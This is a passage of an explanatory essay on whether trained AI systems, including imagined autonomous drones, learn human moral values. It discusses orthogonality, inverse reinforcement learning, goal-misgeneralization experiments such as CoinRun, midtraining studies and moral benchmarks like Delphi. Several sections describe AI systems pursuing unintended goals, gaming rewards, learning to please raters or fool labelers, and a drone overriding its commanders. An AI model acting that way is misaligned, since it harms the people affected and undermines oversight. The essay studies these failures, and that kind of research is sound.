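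Häggström argues that a machine that reconsidered its goal would almost always keep it, because it would judge the alternatives by that same goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips compares that goal with protecting ecosystems. Its only standard for the comparison is the number of paperclips each goal would produce. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so the machine doesn't switch.

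In odd cases, a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would rewrite that goal. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the first machine adopts a new goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Switching would then leave more paperclips than refusing. Häggström also admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine could have a fixed final goal, which someone who expects convergence denies.

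Müller and Cannon object that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes stepping back to ask what the problem is. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which goals matter now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general would stop short of reconsidering its final goal.

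The general's example does not fully support their conclusion, because withdrawing from the battle still serves the aim of winning the war. Dung makes the related point that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best in the world at answering moral questions. The thesis is only that the machine might not care about the answers. Müller and Cannon accept that moral insight without moral motivation is a possible assumption, but they think that those who rely on it need to argue for it.

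Dung argues that internalism doesn't settle the matter, even though it ties moral judgment to motivation by definition. A strong internalist would accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and be completely unmoved by them, but would say that the professor's statements about right and wrong are not genuine moral judgments. Likewise, if a machine states that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the internalist can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but defining moral judgment this way would not have prevented the killing.

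Dung also finds some support for the thesis in how engineers train machines today. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the reward separately from the method the system uses to get better at earning it. Systems that play video games have become very good at collecting points in meaningless ways, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Whether the same holds for a superintelligence's broad abilities is an open question. Some researchers also doubt that a system trained only on labeled examples has goals at all.

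All this shows at most that intelligent machines with bad goals are possible, not how common they would be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two easily confused claims: that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation, and that it is about equally likely to come with any of them. The first could be true and the second false if the way people build machines favors some goals over others.

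The dispute about superintelligence matters less for weapons than it might seem to. A drone that hunts rocket launchers is like the foot soldier: being able to find launchers doesn't make it able to reason about whether it should. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that highly capable instrumental machines could do very significant damage if people design or use them badly.

### Petersen's argument from learned goals

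Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that a superintelligence might well become ethical, using mostly assumptions that Bostrom shares. Petersen starts from the difficulty of stating a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometers long or if no paper is left for it to clip. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

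Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they fit together, because a goal can become more definite by becoming more coherent. He is responding to the objection that a final goal can't be learned: if the machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason was its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal without a reason, the change is arbitrary. But when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has both changed and improved his values, and saying that he wanted happiness all along adds little.

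A coherent agent also has to take its future self into account. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who does not care about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

For software, the boundaries of the self are even less clear, because a program can copy, split or rewrite itself. Petersen argues that such a program would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate program that inherits its goals. It would also see itself as the heir of its designers' goals, and see no sharp line between those designers and other people. It would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen suggests is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

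Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from learning other people's goals to sharing them. An interrogator can learn exactly what a prisoner wants without wanting it too. Petersen mentions a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximize suffering. Petersen also concedes that the argument does not cover a goal simple enough to write down in full. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

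This argument does not apply well to weapons. A weapon's designers have strong reasons to give it a narrow goal, such as destroying launchers of a known type, which is close to the exception that Petersen allows. If a drone did try to reconcile everyone's goals, it would have to include those of enemy soldiers, who want to live. It might then refuse to fire at all, which an army would probably consider a malfunction.

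### A machine that is right and disagrees with us

That refusal might also be correct. Suppose that moral truths exist, that pacifism is the true morality, and that the drone has discovered this and acts because of it. The drone would still disagree with its commander, the lawyers who labeled its training examples and most of the people it was supposed to protect, because human morality would not match the truth.

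The same gap could also lead to everyone's death. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, we suppose that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only total pleasure minus pain matters. A machine that knew this and acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would break them down and use the material. Bostrom discusses a compromise for the case where people can still choose the machine's values. The machine would leave the Milky Way to us and turn the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium.

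If human extinction were ethically the best outcome, Müller and Cannon think that this would undermine the spirit of talking about "risk", and Dung suggests that we probably ought not to resist extinction. But people who ask whether a machine will agree with them morally usually want to know whether they would survive.

Past moral errors make it plausible that a machine's learned morality would differ from human morality. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s and permits slavery because people align it with their values. Most people today would call that a failure. A machine that had found the truth about slavery would have disagreed with many people at the time. We cannot rule out that we are making equally bad errors now.

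There are also possibilities between one true morality and none. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a machine's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. There might instead be several places where they could settle, and the machine's final goals would then depend on the goals its designers gave it at the start.

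### Cooperation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A learner might also arrive at something like human morality without any moral truths, simply because decent behavior pays. Game theorists explain how with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two patrols face each other across a river, and each morning both send soldiers down for water. Each patrol can hold fire on the other's water carriers or shoot them. One patrol's payoffs, in invented units, are these, and the other patrol's are the same with the roles reversed:

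| | The other patrol holds fire | The other patrol shoots |
|---|---|---|
| This patrol holds fire | 3 | 0 |
| This patrol shoots | 5 | 1 |

If the two patrols meet on only one morning, each does better by shooting, whatever the other does. Shooting gets a patrol 5 instead of 3 if the other holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the other shoots. So both shoot and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held fire.

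Now let p be the chance, each morning, that the patrols will face each other again the next day. Suppose the other patrol holds fire until someone shoots at it, and shoots every morning after that. A patrol that always holds fire can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

A patrol that starts shooting gets 5 on the first morning and 1 on each later one:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p)

Holding fire is at least as good as shooting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, or p is at least one half. If p is 0.9, holding fire is worth 30 and shooting is worth 14. If p is 0, holding fire is worth 3 and shooting is worth 5.

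A learner rewarded with these payoffs could therefore come to hold fire without any concept of mercy. Street uses similar reasoning, which biologists call reciprocal altruism, to explain why people feel they should return favors. But repetition only makes cooperation possible. If the other patrol shoots every morning regardless, the best reply is to shoot back every morning, even when p is 0.9, so two learners that began by shooting might never stop.

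If a drone replaces one patrol, kills the water carriers and flies on, the people it kills will never meet it again, so p is 0 for that encounter. A drone that explodes on its target has no future encounters with anyone. Even a drone that returns to base doesn't need water, trade or mercy from the people below, so it gains nothing from their future goodwill. The country that sent it may gain a lot from that goodwill, because the enemy can mistreat its captured soldiers or shell its towns. But that incentive affects the drone's behavior only if engineers build it into the reward.

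An incentive to cooperate also protects people only as far as they can return a favor or take revenge. Wounded soldiers, prisoners and small children can do little of either, yet they are among those an attacker most needs a reason to spare. Darwin observed that social animals extend their sympathy and help only to members of "the same association". A drone could likewise cooperate with its own side and give no weight to the welfare of anyone else.

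Bostrom suggests that an agent nobody trusts will miss out on good deals, so it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Two trading programs might do this by showing each other their code, but an army is unlikely to let the enemy inspect its drones.

Acting on reciprocity can even mean committing a war crime. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who are trying to surrender. The essay supposes that the aircraft had information about an earlier fake surrender that caused heavy losses on its own side. The second patrol in the river example likewise answers one betrayal with another. But the soldiers in this column have laid down their weapons and have not tricked anyone.

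### Selecting the most moral machine

Engineers might try to recreate the conditions in which cooperation evolved. Lin and colleagues report an idea from game theory and evolutionary psychology that a computer simulation could reproduce tendencies such as cooperation and care for the young. They also quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in 2002 that artificial life experiments had not taken off by themselves as biological systems do. Even a simulation that produced cooperation would have the limits just described, because its creatures would learn to cooperate with whoever could affect their success.

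The alternative is to breed drones for morality directly, but this is circular, as Lin and colleagues noted, because engineers must already know what "most moral" means before they can select for it. Selection could then help engineers build a drone that meets the standard, but they could not use it to work out what the standard should be.

They could instead use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as the number of civilians left alive after each simulated mission. But a drone that never fired would get a perfect score. If they added points for enemy soldiers killed, they would have to decide how many points a soldier and a civilian are each worth, which is the same question about k as in the convoy example.

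Selecting for general kindness would not suit a military either. Lin and colleagues point out that a military does not want a robot that is always altruistic, because the robot has to be able to kill the right people. Selection for kindness would not determine who those people are, so someone has to specify them.

### Starting from human writing

A system that learns from human writing does not have to rediscover morality, because people have already written a great deal of it down. In 2012 Bostrom expected an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build than one with human-like values. Developers of language models have since taken a different approach, starting with systems that imitate people, including how people talk about morality.

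That makes some agreement likely. Suppose a model has to continue a story in which a soldier shoots a prisoner and a friend sees it. To predict the next page well, it has to represent that the friend may be horrified, the soldier may lie and an officer may call it murder. Most writers assume that such things are wrong, just as nearly every record that Curry and colleagues examined approved of the same seven kinds of behavior. Where people mostly agree, a model that copies them will tend to agree too, and later tests have measured how often it does.

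The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to think that a machine's morality could go beyond what it says. As Dung reports, Railton (2020) suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond properly to the rest of the world may depend on each other. Part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two kinds of learning do depend on each other, a machine that became generally intelligent would by default become sensitive to moral considerations, and engineers could not easily remove that sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Railton does not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

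Dung's reply again concerns motivation. Sensitivity to a moral consideration is an ability that can serve different goals. A model that reliably recognizes when soldiers are surrendering could help a drone spare them, or help it find people who won't shoot back. If Railton's suggestion is right, the machine is more likely to notice the surrender, which is valuable. But moral learning would have to shape the machine's goals as well as its perception to make it likely to hold fire too.

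Human writing also includes war propaganda, defenses of slavery and the memoirs of unrepentant killers, and a model trained to predict all of it has to be able to continue those too. What people write about mercy may be a poor guide to what they do when they are frightened or angry. Later training on rewards can strengthen or weaken the decent patterns a model has learned. The same writing is also compatible with many different rules for cases that nobody has written about, which is a problem for every kind of moral example.

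Many weapons would not have this head start. A network trained only on aerial images of vehicles has never processed a sentence about mercy. Engineers could attach a language model to it, but that model would be judging the image network's description of the scene. If the image network misclassified the medic's use of a knife as an attack on a wounded man, the language model might reason correctly from a false description.

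People keep learning morality from one another after childhood, largely through criticism, and The Gradient proposes that military robots should too. Under the mechanism it calls "machine guilt", a robot that people blamed would register that it had done wrong and how seriously, then revise how it represents similar actions, without needing to feel anything. This could correct mistakes that no written text had anticipated, but only after the robot had made them. The lessons would also depend on who did the blaming, which in the essay is "relevant personnel". If those personnel thought that the surrendering soldiers deserved what the robot did to them, it would learn that it had done nothing wrong.

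## Why moral examples do not settle what a machine learns

A robot that learned from biased personnel would pick up their mistakes, but a machine can also learn the wrong rule from teachers who make none. Suppose engineers train a drone on 8,000 recordings of people whom military lawyers have correctly marked as lawful targets or not. By chance, every lawful target in the recordings carries a rifle and no civilian does. The lawyers applied a legal rule, to attack only people who are taking part in hostilities. A cruder rule, to attack anyone with a rifle, gives the same answer on every recording. A network that follows either rule has a training error of zero, so the error cannot distinguish between them.

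The rules differ on people who don't appear in the recordings:

| Person below the drone | "Attack the armed" | "Attack those taking part in hostilities" |
|---|---|---|
| A shepherd with a rifle to protect his flock from wolves | Attack | Hold fire |
| A soldier surrendering with his rifle held over his head | Attack | Hold fire |
| An unarmed fighter radioing targets to a mortar crew | Hold fire | Attack |

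Other rules fit the recordings too. Describe each person by two yes-or-no features: whether they carry a rifle and whether they are taking part in the fighting. That makes four combinations. A rule has to give an answer for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The recordings settle the answers for armed fighters and unarmed civilians but leave the other two combinations open, so 2² = 4 rules fit perfectly. The drone could attack everyone who is armed, everyone who is fighting, only people who are both, or anyone who is either. In general, with n features and recordings that cover m of the 2ⁿ combinations, the number of rules that fit is

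2^(2ⁿ − m)

Ten features make 1,024 combinations. Recordings that covered 1,000 of them would still leave 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. With more recordings of the same kind, the engineers would be surer of the drone's score on armed fighters and unarmed civilians, but they still would not know which rule it had learned. Adding recordings of armed shepherds would eliminate the simple rule of attacking anyone who has a rifle. But the drone might then learn to attack anyone who has a rifle and no sheep, and it would still kill the surrendering soldier.

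Correct labels do not settle what a machine learns either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns from correct labels to predict whether computer code is correct. It might learn to predict correctness, or to predict what a human engineer would say, and the two differ on code written to fool the engineer. Similarly, the drone might learn to predict what the lawyers would say instead of what is lawful. The enemy might fool the lawyers by dressing prisoners in its own uniforms and giving them wooden rifles. A drone that had learned to predict the lawyers' judgments would then fire, even if its sensors could tell wood from metal.

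### Inferring a goal from behavior

Engineers could instead try to find the goal behind the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward that would explain observed behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the quality of its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%.

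*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method and described all the rewards that would make a given pattern of behavior the best choice. That set is always large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is equally good when nothing matters. A commander's record of strikes is therefore consistent with the commander caring about nothing. Early methods avoided this useless answer by looking for the reward under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

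Plausible rewards are harder to eliminate. Under the convoy rule, a commander approves an attack when its military advantage is more than k times the number of civilians it would kill. If she approves an attack worth 10 that would kill one civilian and refuses one worth 10 that would kill five, k could be anything from 2 up to just under 10. If she also refuses an attack worth 10 that would kill three, k must be at least 3.3. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about someone's best choices does not reveal the reward, but that varied circumstances can reduce the ambiguity, as the third attack does here.

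The commander's beliefs are unknown too. She may have refused the third attack because she values civilians highly, or because she doubted that the launcher was real. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns. Someone's behavior in |S| situations with |A| possible actions in each consists of |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities. Their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to and how much they discount the future add up to

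1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers. With ten situations and three actions, an observer has 20 numbers from which to infer 321. Researchers make the problem solvable by adding assumptions, for example that the reward has a simple known form.

### The sentry who fires in panic

The discussion so far has assumed that the person acts rationally on their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer when the person may not. It models a person as a reward R, which represents their values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R).

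Consider a sentry at a checkpoint at night. He calmly waves cars through, but when one backfires he usually panics and shoots the driver. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

- He wants to protect his unit and spare civilians, but sudden noises make him panic.
- He wants to kill people whose cars backfire, and he is good at it.
- He wants nothing, and all his behavior is reflex.
- He wants to harm his unit and kill civilians, but he is so bad at pursuing these aims that he usually does the opposite.

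Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behavior. They prove this with a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward is. Watching the sentry for longer wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the observer can predict everything he will do. His remorse afterwards is also behavior, so to use it as evidence of his values, the observer has to assume that it is a better guide to them than the shooting was.

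The choice of explanation matters because engineers want a drone that shares the sentry's values without his mistakes. If they think he panicked, the drone will hold fire when a car backfires. If they think he wants to kill those drivers, the drone will shoot them faster than he did. If they accept the last explanation, the drone will try to kill every civilian at the checkpoint.

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanation that the sentry wants nothing requires little more than a description of his behavior. The one about panic also has to include what he values, what frightens him and how far fear distorts his choices. The last explanation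 reverses both his values and the way he pursues them, so it is almost exactly as simple as the one about panic.

Part of this argument is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations like "he wants nothing" are close to the simplest possible, but give only informal arguments that the sensible explanation is more complex. If the sentry's wants and fears do produce his behavior, describing them might also be the shortest way to describe that behavior. Even then, the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer, and the choice of programming language could change which was shorter. A weapon that chose the simpler explanation would therefore be relying on a very small difference.

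### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People often agree when they judge each other's values and mistakes. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will let machines infer the rest.

The sentry shows how much one assumption can do. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. In one common version, if V is how much more the sentry values firing than holding fire, in suitable units, then

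V = ln( chance of firing / chance of holding fire )

If he fires at 80% of the cars that backfire, then V = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the method counts his panic as a preference for killing these drivers. If we assume that a loud noise can frighten him but cannot change how much he values a driver's life, we can estimate his values from how he treats quiet cars. If he fires at 1% of those, his values give V = ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, and panic accounts for the 6-point difference. A drone that acted on his values without the panic would hold fire even when a car backfired.

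But that assumption did not come from the data, and it might be wrong. If attackers have recently opened fire at checkpoints, a bang is some evidence that the driver is an attacker. Part of the 6 points is then sound judgment, and someone has to decide how much.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how wrong an assumed model of human behavior can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about values. They doubt that anyone can remove all errors from such a model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also cite a 2021 experimental study in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. This finding supports the practical reply, because the model does not have to be perfect to be useful.

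The reply is more convincing for driving than for war. Drivers choose routes millions of times under similar conditions, and a mistaken inference delays someone by a few minutes. Soldiers make fewer decisions to kill, often in fear and with poor information, so there is less data to separate their values from their errors. A mistake may also kill everyone who could have complained about it.

Language models raise the same problem, because developers often train them on people's choices between pairs of answers and treat those choices as true preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether anyone can identify a rater's biases from such behavior. Raters who favor answers that confirm their beliefs can teach a model to repeat those beliefs to them. An officer who rated a targeting assistant's advice could likewise teach it to confirm the officer's suspicions.

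### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right reward. The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior.

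Langosco and colleagues then tested the system on levels with the coin in random places. It still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In another of their games, the system earned points only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests were plentiful and keys scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for.

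Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, such as one based on simpler features. This is worrying in the drone's case because a rifle is visible in a single image, while whether a person is taking part in hostilities depends on what they are doing and why.

The system went for the coin far more often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the system to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported that a system generalized correctly when it kept learning on the new levels without any reward information. Training therefore doesn't have to cover every case, but it does need cases that separate the goals. The experimenters could supply those cases because they had created the ambiguity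 themselves. An army may not notice that every lawful target in its training examples has a rifle until its drone kills a shepherd who carries one.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a training method intended to prevent the problem. Regret is the difference between the reward a system earns and the most it could have earned, and a minimax method tries to make the largest regret as small as possible. This should focus training on rare levels where a system with the wrong goal does badly. For a weapon, though, engineers would need a simulator that could generate the case of the armed shepherd and a reward that scored his death correctly.

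Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 systems to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then offered each system pairs of objects it had never had to choose between. Each system's choices were consistent enough that a simple ranking of the objects predicted which one it would favor in about 90% of new pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features the second goal did not share. If the same holds for weapons, a drone retrained for a new war might keep some of its preferences from the previous war.

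Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced the choices more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in one of their mazes, where a system trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Engineers can't assume all learners will resolve an ambiguity the same way. But Brown and Young could predict many of the preferences from a system's training history, so the outcome isn't arbitrary.

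Language models can learn different values from identical examples, depending on what they read beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model on the same stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first read documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordability, and the other, documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Explaining the reasons behind examples can therefore help determine which values a model learns from them. In simulated office tasks, a similar method cut one model's rate of harmful actions, such as leaking company secrets, from 68% to 5%.

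Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that this effect can be fragile. Their models had to choose crews for trading ships, either by following an ethical charter or by maximizing profit. They trained one model on a large body of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

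Two percent of the training cases were enough to largely correct the goal in CoinRun and to overturn it here. Most of the examples in both experiments fit either goal, so the few that fit only one had a lot of influence. If the same were true of the drone, 160 recordings of armed shepherds wrongly marked as targets might teach it the rifle rule, because none of the other 7,840 recordings would contradict that rule. These experiments used games and an invented trading world, so the percentages may not apply to weapons.

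The charter also had rules that the training examples never demonstrated. The model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. Reading about a rule helped, but it was a poor substitute for seeing the rule applied. A drone whose training described the duty to accept surrender but never showed a surrender might also follow that duty unreliably.

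### A wrong goal, poor perception or the wrong weights

Suppose a drone fires at a rocket launcher and kills three armed shepherds standing beside it. The launcher is worth 10 on the scale used earlier, and the lawyers count each civilian life as 5, so they would have refused the attack. Three different faults could have caused it:

- **Wrong goal.** The drone attacks anyone with a rifle, and the shepherds had rifles.
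- **Poor perception.** The drone's goal is to attack only people who are fighting, but it mistook the shepherds for the launcher's crew.
- **Wrong weights.** The drone recognized the shepherds as civilians but counted each life as 2 instead of 5.

An observer on the ground would see the same explosion in each case. Engineers could tell the faults apart by replaying the attack in a simulator with one thing changed at a time:

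| Replay | Wrong goal | Poor perception | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher is gone and the view is clear | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| The launcher is there and the drone's input correctly identifies the shepherds as civilians | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison between the system that ran past the coin and one that failed because they had changed the contrast of its images. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scored its systems on both the intended goal and the unintended one. A system that does badly on the intended goal but well on the unintended one is still competent, which suggests that the problem is its goal.

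Asking a system about its morality may not reveal what it has learned. The charter models that Baines and colleagues trained with and without the 2% of profit examples gave similar answers about the charter in conversation, though they chose very different crews. The researchers exposed the difference by varying the price of following the charter. The model trained with the profit examples followed it less as the price rose, while the other hardly changed. Testers could find a drone's k in the same way, by varying the value of the target and the number of civilians until its decision changed.

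A list of principles can leave open how much weight each one should get. Anthropic tested language models on scenarios that forced a choice between legitimate values, drawn from a catalog of 3,307 values. Where the written guidance didn't resolve a conflict, the models often made different choices.

Real systems can have several of these faults at once. A single network that turns images directly into decisions to fire may have no separate step where engineers can insert the word "civilian". They would have to alter the image until anyone could recognize the shepherds, without being sure that they had changed nothing else that mattered. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to machines, since the same outputs can fit several combinations of goals and errors. But engineers can replay a scene thousands of times to a drone whose network is frozen, which they can't do with a human sentry.

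Langosco and colleagues suggest that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable system can pursue the wrong goal effectively, while an incapable one only causes accidents. This distinction matters less for weapons than for video games, because an accident with a missile also kills people. It still matters a great deal for repair, because each fault needs a different one. A sharper camera would help the drone that mistook the shepherds for a crew, but it would make the drone that attacks anyone with a rifle better at finding shepherds. It would not fix the drone with the wrong weights, because someone would still have to decide what k should be.

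## How closely trained systems match human moral judgment

The drones in the earlier examples are imaginary, but researchers have measured the moral judgment of many real systems. Nearly all of those systems are language models, and nearly all the tests are written questions. The models usually agree with people on easy questions, but their answers to hard ones can depend on the wording. A model that answers well may still behave badly when it has a task to finish.

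### The first moral tests

In 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany presented the Moral Choice Machine, which extracts moral verdicts from ordinary writing. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, explain how it works. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Let q be the list for a question such as "Should I kill people?", a the list for "Yes, I should" and b the list for "No, I should not". The system computes

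score = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

Here cos is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A positive score means "yes" fits the question better. The final score is the average over ten phrasings of the question.

*Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019) describes a system that gave killing people a negative score and killing time a positive one. It also scored putting a slice of bread in the toaster higher than putting a hamster in it. When Schramowski and colleagues retrained the system on books and news from 1510 to 2009, the scores changed with the texts. Writing evidently reflects the morals of its time, including those we have since given up. But the experiment was a weak measure of agreement with people, because its main check compared the scores with word associations from other texts.

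*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger test, the ETHICS dataset, with more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and everyday right and wrong, all from English speakers. The researchers discarded scenarios on which people disagreed, so the test measures whether a model's verdicts match people's on easy cases. Even so, the best model of 2020 averaged only 71.0%, and 47.9% on a harder set filtered to remove superficial clues. Random guessing would get 24.2%, because several tasks give credit only for answering a whole group of related questions correctly.

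Some of the mistakes were bizarre. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one model to rank situations by how pleasant they were. It ranked winning $100,000 above winning $101,000 and rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident. The models were also bad at detecting controversy. Given one disputed scenario and one clear one, they were less certain about the disputed one only 56 to 69% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A weapon with that weakness would often fail to recognize the cases it should refer to a person.

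### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI trained on 1.7 million human moral judgments of everyday situations. Most of these judgments came from educated white Americans working online. On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the human label 92.8% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not trained on these labels, matched it 79.5% of the time.

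That gap probably overstates how much more morality Delphi had learned. GPT-3, an older model than GPT-4, scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with a few dozen. Its low score without examples may largely reflect unfamiliarity with how the labelers used their labels. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on one thousandth of its examples, which suggests most of the cases were easy.

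The labels also cover more than morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's answers included medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad") and a religious rule (Mormons should not drink coffee). A high score on such a mixture is hard to interpret as a measure of moral judgment.

Delphi's verdicts changed with context. It answered that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this more systematically with 259 new situations of varying complexity. When they added a detail to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, but by the same amount only 74.5% of the time. Delphi in this respect resembles the drone that weighs the same considerations as the lawyers but has a different k.

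Other failures came out when the public got access to Delphi in 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors easily got Delphi to make racist and pro-genocide statements, and that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, and objected only when the amount was $15 billion. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

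To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people into 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and also above average for people from regions at war. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall rate dropped to 0.2%, perhaps because Delphi had partly treated the original statements as claims about how the world is. But it still rejected the rights of some groups, such as homeless people and North Koreans, more often. A military has more reason than most users to worry about the higher rejection rate for people from war zones, since it will use its weapons where they live.

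### Driverless cars again

Later researchers gave language models the same kind of driverless-car dilemmas that millions of people had answered on the Moral Machine website. For example, in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) tested 52 models on at least 5,000 dilemmas each. They measured how much each of nine factors changed a character's chance of survival. Each factor compares two groups, and a score of 100 means that a model always spares the first group, 0 means that it has no preference, and −100 means that it always spares the second.

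| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | Over 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 50 | Over 50 | −40 |
| Fit over unfit | 20 | −10 | −10 | −50 |

Most of the models agreed with people about sparing humans and sparing the larger group, but many showed stronger preferences than people did. People spared the humans about four times in five (a preference of 60), while GPT-4 spared them more than 19 times in 20. This may be partly because a model tends to repeat one answer where people are divided. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match the majority in every dilemma, but its results would not reflect the minority's views.

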